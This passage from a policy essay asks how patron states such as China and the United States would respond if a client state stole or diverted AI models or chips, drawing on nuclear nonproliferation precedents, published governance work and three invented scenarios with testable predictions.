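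**Chips.** A patron has a better chance of limiting how much the client can do with the model. A thousand copies of the model in the example would need 8,000 powerful chips, and a patron can make those chips harder to buy, smuggle or rent.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, specialists in military technology, doubt that such controls can hold for long. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that AI has no input as easy to control as uranium or plutonium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of them into China, other countries may learn to make them, and better algorithms let each chip do more. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, adds that small models, hidden training and openly released weights weaken controls based on computing power.

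These objections are strong against a worldwide system of control but weaker when one patron is dealing with one poor client, especially if the client has no other supplier. Even so, a single server could search for software flaws day and night. Denying chips would reduce the number of attacks a client could run at once, but it might not prevent the first serious one.

**Ageing.** Horowitz and Kahn also point out in the AI Frontiers article that even an old and simple nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the value of an AI system depends on how well it performs. A stolen model loses its advantage as its developer and others release better ones. This gives the patron an excuse to wait, but it also gives the patron a second chance. A client that wants to keep up has to steal again, and pressure after the first theft might prevent the next. Nuclear patrons rarely had this chance,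 because a country that has learned to enrich uranium does not need to steal the method again.

The client may also catch up by itself, in which case a patron that denied it a model or the chips to train one would only delay it. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, expected up to eight new nuclear states by 1973 and thought the cost of nuclear weapons might then fall by a factor of two to five. Kembery cites a projection that the cost of training a model to any given level will fall about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train now would cost about $1 million five years later.

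Toner accepts this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* and recommends preparing during the "adaptation buffer," the interval between when a leading model first gains a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes widely available. A patron that agreed with her might strengthen its own banks and power grid and leave its client alone.

**Open models.** Stealing a model matters less if the client can download one nearly as good. If a client could do 80 units of harm with a free model and 100 with a stolen one, pressure that stopped the theft would prevent only 20. Highly enriched uranium had no downloadable substitute, so the patron had far more to gain from pressure in the nuclear case. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) argues that once people can run a capable open model on their own hardware, nobody can enforce its safeguards or check how they use it.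 It concludes that controls modelled on nuclear safeguards are no longer enough, and suggests taxing developers according to the danger their products create.

This could produce inaction that looks like the nuclear precedents but has a different cause. The Reagan administration held back even though it thought a Pakistani bomb would do serious harm, whereas a patron might ignore an AI theft because it thought the theft had added little. The gap between free and restricted models could still matter for particular abilities. American officials evidently thought so in July 2026, when, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, they still limited Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users.

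**Evidence.** Centrifuge smugglers left crates, invoices and sometimes particles of enriched uranium, which inspectors traced to Khan's laboratory. A thief who copies a file may leave only a few entries in a computer log. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) explains that AI-driven hacking tools pose a related problem because they are cheap and their use is easy to deny, and because a government that reveals the software flaws it has found can no longer exploit them.

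The victim of a theft would face a similar choice, because it might know who took its model only through its own spies inside the thief's network, and publishing the evidence could end that access. American agencies had the same worry about their intercepts of Khan's business. A patron that preferred not to act could then ask for better proof, as the State Department did for years over the Chinese missiles in Pakistan. Without good evidence, the patron would count as ignorant rather than tolerant under the definition used here. AI theft may therefore produce many cases in which nobody outside the patron's government can tell whether it was ignorant or tolerant.

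**Harm to the patron.** Neither China nor the United States had much reason to fear that Pakistan would use its bomb against them. The damage from hacking is less predictable, because Chinese and American organisations run much of the same software and an attack can spread beyond its target. Anthropic let about 150 organisations in 15 countries use its Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. MacCarthy and Schonander note that no Chinese institution was among them and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. If North Korea stole such a model, Chinese networks might be among the less prepared targets.

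A client that depends on its patron would probably try to avoid attacking it. But hackers who steal for money have fewer reasons for restraint than generals with a nuclear weapon, and they may not know who owns the accounts they empty. This is the only difference that clearly makes a patron more likely to police its client than in the nuclear cases.

The fifth premise is therefore more convincing about a patron's motives than about its opportunities. A patron could still need its client or fear the client's collapse, but it might not get the years of warning that the United States had with Pakistan.

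### What published work says about AI nonproliferation

Most published comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons do not address how a patron treats a client. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and sorted them into four other areas: the early years of a new technology, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. She also cites several researchers who warn that there has been only one nuclear age and that it cannot be rerun.

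*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, adapts nuclear strategy directly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It proposes that the great powers deter each other from seizing a monopoly on superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). For weaker actors, it recommends nonproliferation, which Hatz summarizes as controlling chips, securing model weights and preventing misuse by technical means. The strategy relies on every government's interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists.

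That common interest is plausible when the recipients are terrorists but doubtful when they are client states. The United States would probably treat North Korea as a dangerous recipient, while China is promising its leader firm support. American and Chinese experts have concentrated on non-state groups, which are the easier problem. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays from a dialogue between the two countries, examines whether they could coordinate against misuse by such groups.

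Critics of the strategy have mostly attacked its theory of deterrence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lays out the strategy's assumptions, the first being that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress would be harder to observe than the strategy assumes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that such deterrence would probably be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving, and dangerous if some government had not understood the threat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

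A great power would rarely expect a client to overpower it, so it would have less reason to run the risks of sabotage. But sabotage might still suit a patron because it could disable a client's servers in secret and avoid a public quarrel, whereas everyone would notice if it cut off the client's oil. If the client had a second copy of the model elsewhere, the sabotage would achieve little.

Other critics reject the nuclear model more broadly. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and limit. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that a sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes makes nonproliferation easier, and that AI has no such line. The contrast is real but less sharp than it sounds, since centrifuges serve both civil and military purposes.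 The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* warns that adversaries, especially states, can match leading AI abilities within months, though this describes China much better than North Korea.

If these critics are right that AI will spread no matter what governments do, pressure on one client would achieve less, which gives patrons another reason to hold back.

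Jane Vaynman, whose work with Coe explained why the superpowers cooperated to restrain their allies, wrote a chapter on AI with Tristan Volpe in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They argue that a deal between two powers would not be enough, because several governments have advanced AI and companies may matter as much as states. They also place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look so alike that inspectors could check compliance only by examining secret code and data. Inspectors at a nuclear power station, by contrast, learn little about a country's other weapons.

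Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by requiring digital marks or separate hardware. Members would make compliance a condition for receiving military AI or security guarantees. This would give patrons an agreed standard to hold their clients to. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the scheme would work only if cheating brought no more than a small and short-lived advantage. Without an agreement of this kind, neither the United States nor China could count on the other to restrain its clients, and each would have less reason to restrain its own.

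### Case one: North Korea steals an American model

The three cases that follow are invented. In each, the patron has good evidence of the theft. The predictions are inferences from the precedents. Their deadlines are arbitrary, but without deadlines the predictions could never be proved wrong.

Suppose American investigators trace the theft of a leading model to a North Korean hacking group and show China their evidence. China would probably first say that it opposes all hacking, question the evidence and resist new sanctions. It might privately warn Kim not to use the model against Chinese targets, but it would keep supplying oil to North Korea and trading with it. China rejected the American charges of distillation within a day, and the theft would again hurt its main rival. China might even ask for a copy, since it was once a customer for the centrifuge technology that Khan had stolen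 from Europe.

Serious damage inside China would probably change this response, and so might an American threat against Chinese banks or technology companies. China would then likely restrict North Korea's access to chips and rented computers before it reduced oil shipments. Losing chips would annoy Kim without endangering his government, so China could do this with much less fear of a collapse.

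The prediction would be wrong if China publicly blamed North Korea for the theft, or supported new United Nations sanctions over it, within three months of seeing the evidence, even though no attack had harmed China and the United States had not threatened Chinese companies. It would also be wrong if China secretly halted chip sales in the same conditions, but outsiders might never find out.

### Case two: North Korea steals a Chinese model

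In this case China is both the patron and the victim. Most Chinese models are open, so the case matters only for closed ones, such as the unreleased models that Chinese officials discussed protecting in July 2026.

The nearest precedent is the American response to Pakistani smuggling in the 1980s, when the authorities arrested Pakistani smugglers on American soil but the government waived the penalty for Pakistan. China would probably respond in a similar way at first. It would detain anyone in China who helped, tighten security at the company and complain to Kim in private. It would not announce a penalty against North Korea, because a public accusation would embarrass both governments and reveal that a Chinese company had lost a valuable model.

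China would probably go further if North Korea used the model against Chinese targets or sold it to someone else. China could then cut the thieves' access to Chinese networks and computing services. China might do very little if the company was about to release the model openly anyway.

An announced penalty or a deliberate cut in trade within three months, before the model had done any further harm, would prove the prediction wrong. So would clear evidence that China had known for a year and taken no action against anyone involved. Silence alone would prove nothing, because China could have acted in secret. This is the least certain of the three predictions because it relies mainly on one precedent, and in that case the courts and Congress made it hard for the American authorities to hide the smuggling.

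### Case three: an American partner diverts chips or weights

Suppose a country hosts American military bases and a large data centre full of American chips, and its government secretly lets a Chinese company use several thousand of those chips without the required licence. Washington would probably first penalise the companies involved, hold up further chip licences and protest in private. The bases and arms sales would continue. American officials treated Pakistan's suppliers this way in the 1980s, and the chip rules of 2026 likewise put the burden on exporters and data centres.

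The partner might threaten to buy from China. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Toner discussed reports that the United Arab Emirates would get hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips. She said that companies defend such sales by warning that China will sell to the buyer if they don't, and she agreed with the interviewer that China could not make the chips. That goes too far, since China does make AI chips, but the National Institute for Public Policy judged in July 2026 that China was behind in the hardware needed to run advanced models, which would weaken the partner's threat.

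If the partner's intelligence service copied an American model's weights, the United States would probably react faster than it did to nuclear proliferation. Its June 2026 order to Anthropic came three days after the release of Fable 5, even though nobody had publicly accused a partner of theft. The United States would probably start by cutting the partner off from newer models and removing any remaining weights from its data centres, but arms sales would likely continue at first.

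An attack on Americans that used the diverted chips or stolen weights would make a harsher response more likely. So would a law that, like the Pressler amendment, tied arms sales to a yearly certification. A war in which the United States needed the partner's bases would make one less likely, and might lead officials to overlook the companies as well.

The prediction would understate the American response if, within three months of confirming that the partner's government was responsible, the United States suspended major arms deliveries or its security guarantee without Congress forcing it to. It would overstate the response if American officials kept approving chips for the same companies on the same terms, or left the partner's access to new models unchanged after a theft of weights.
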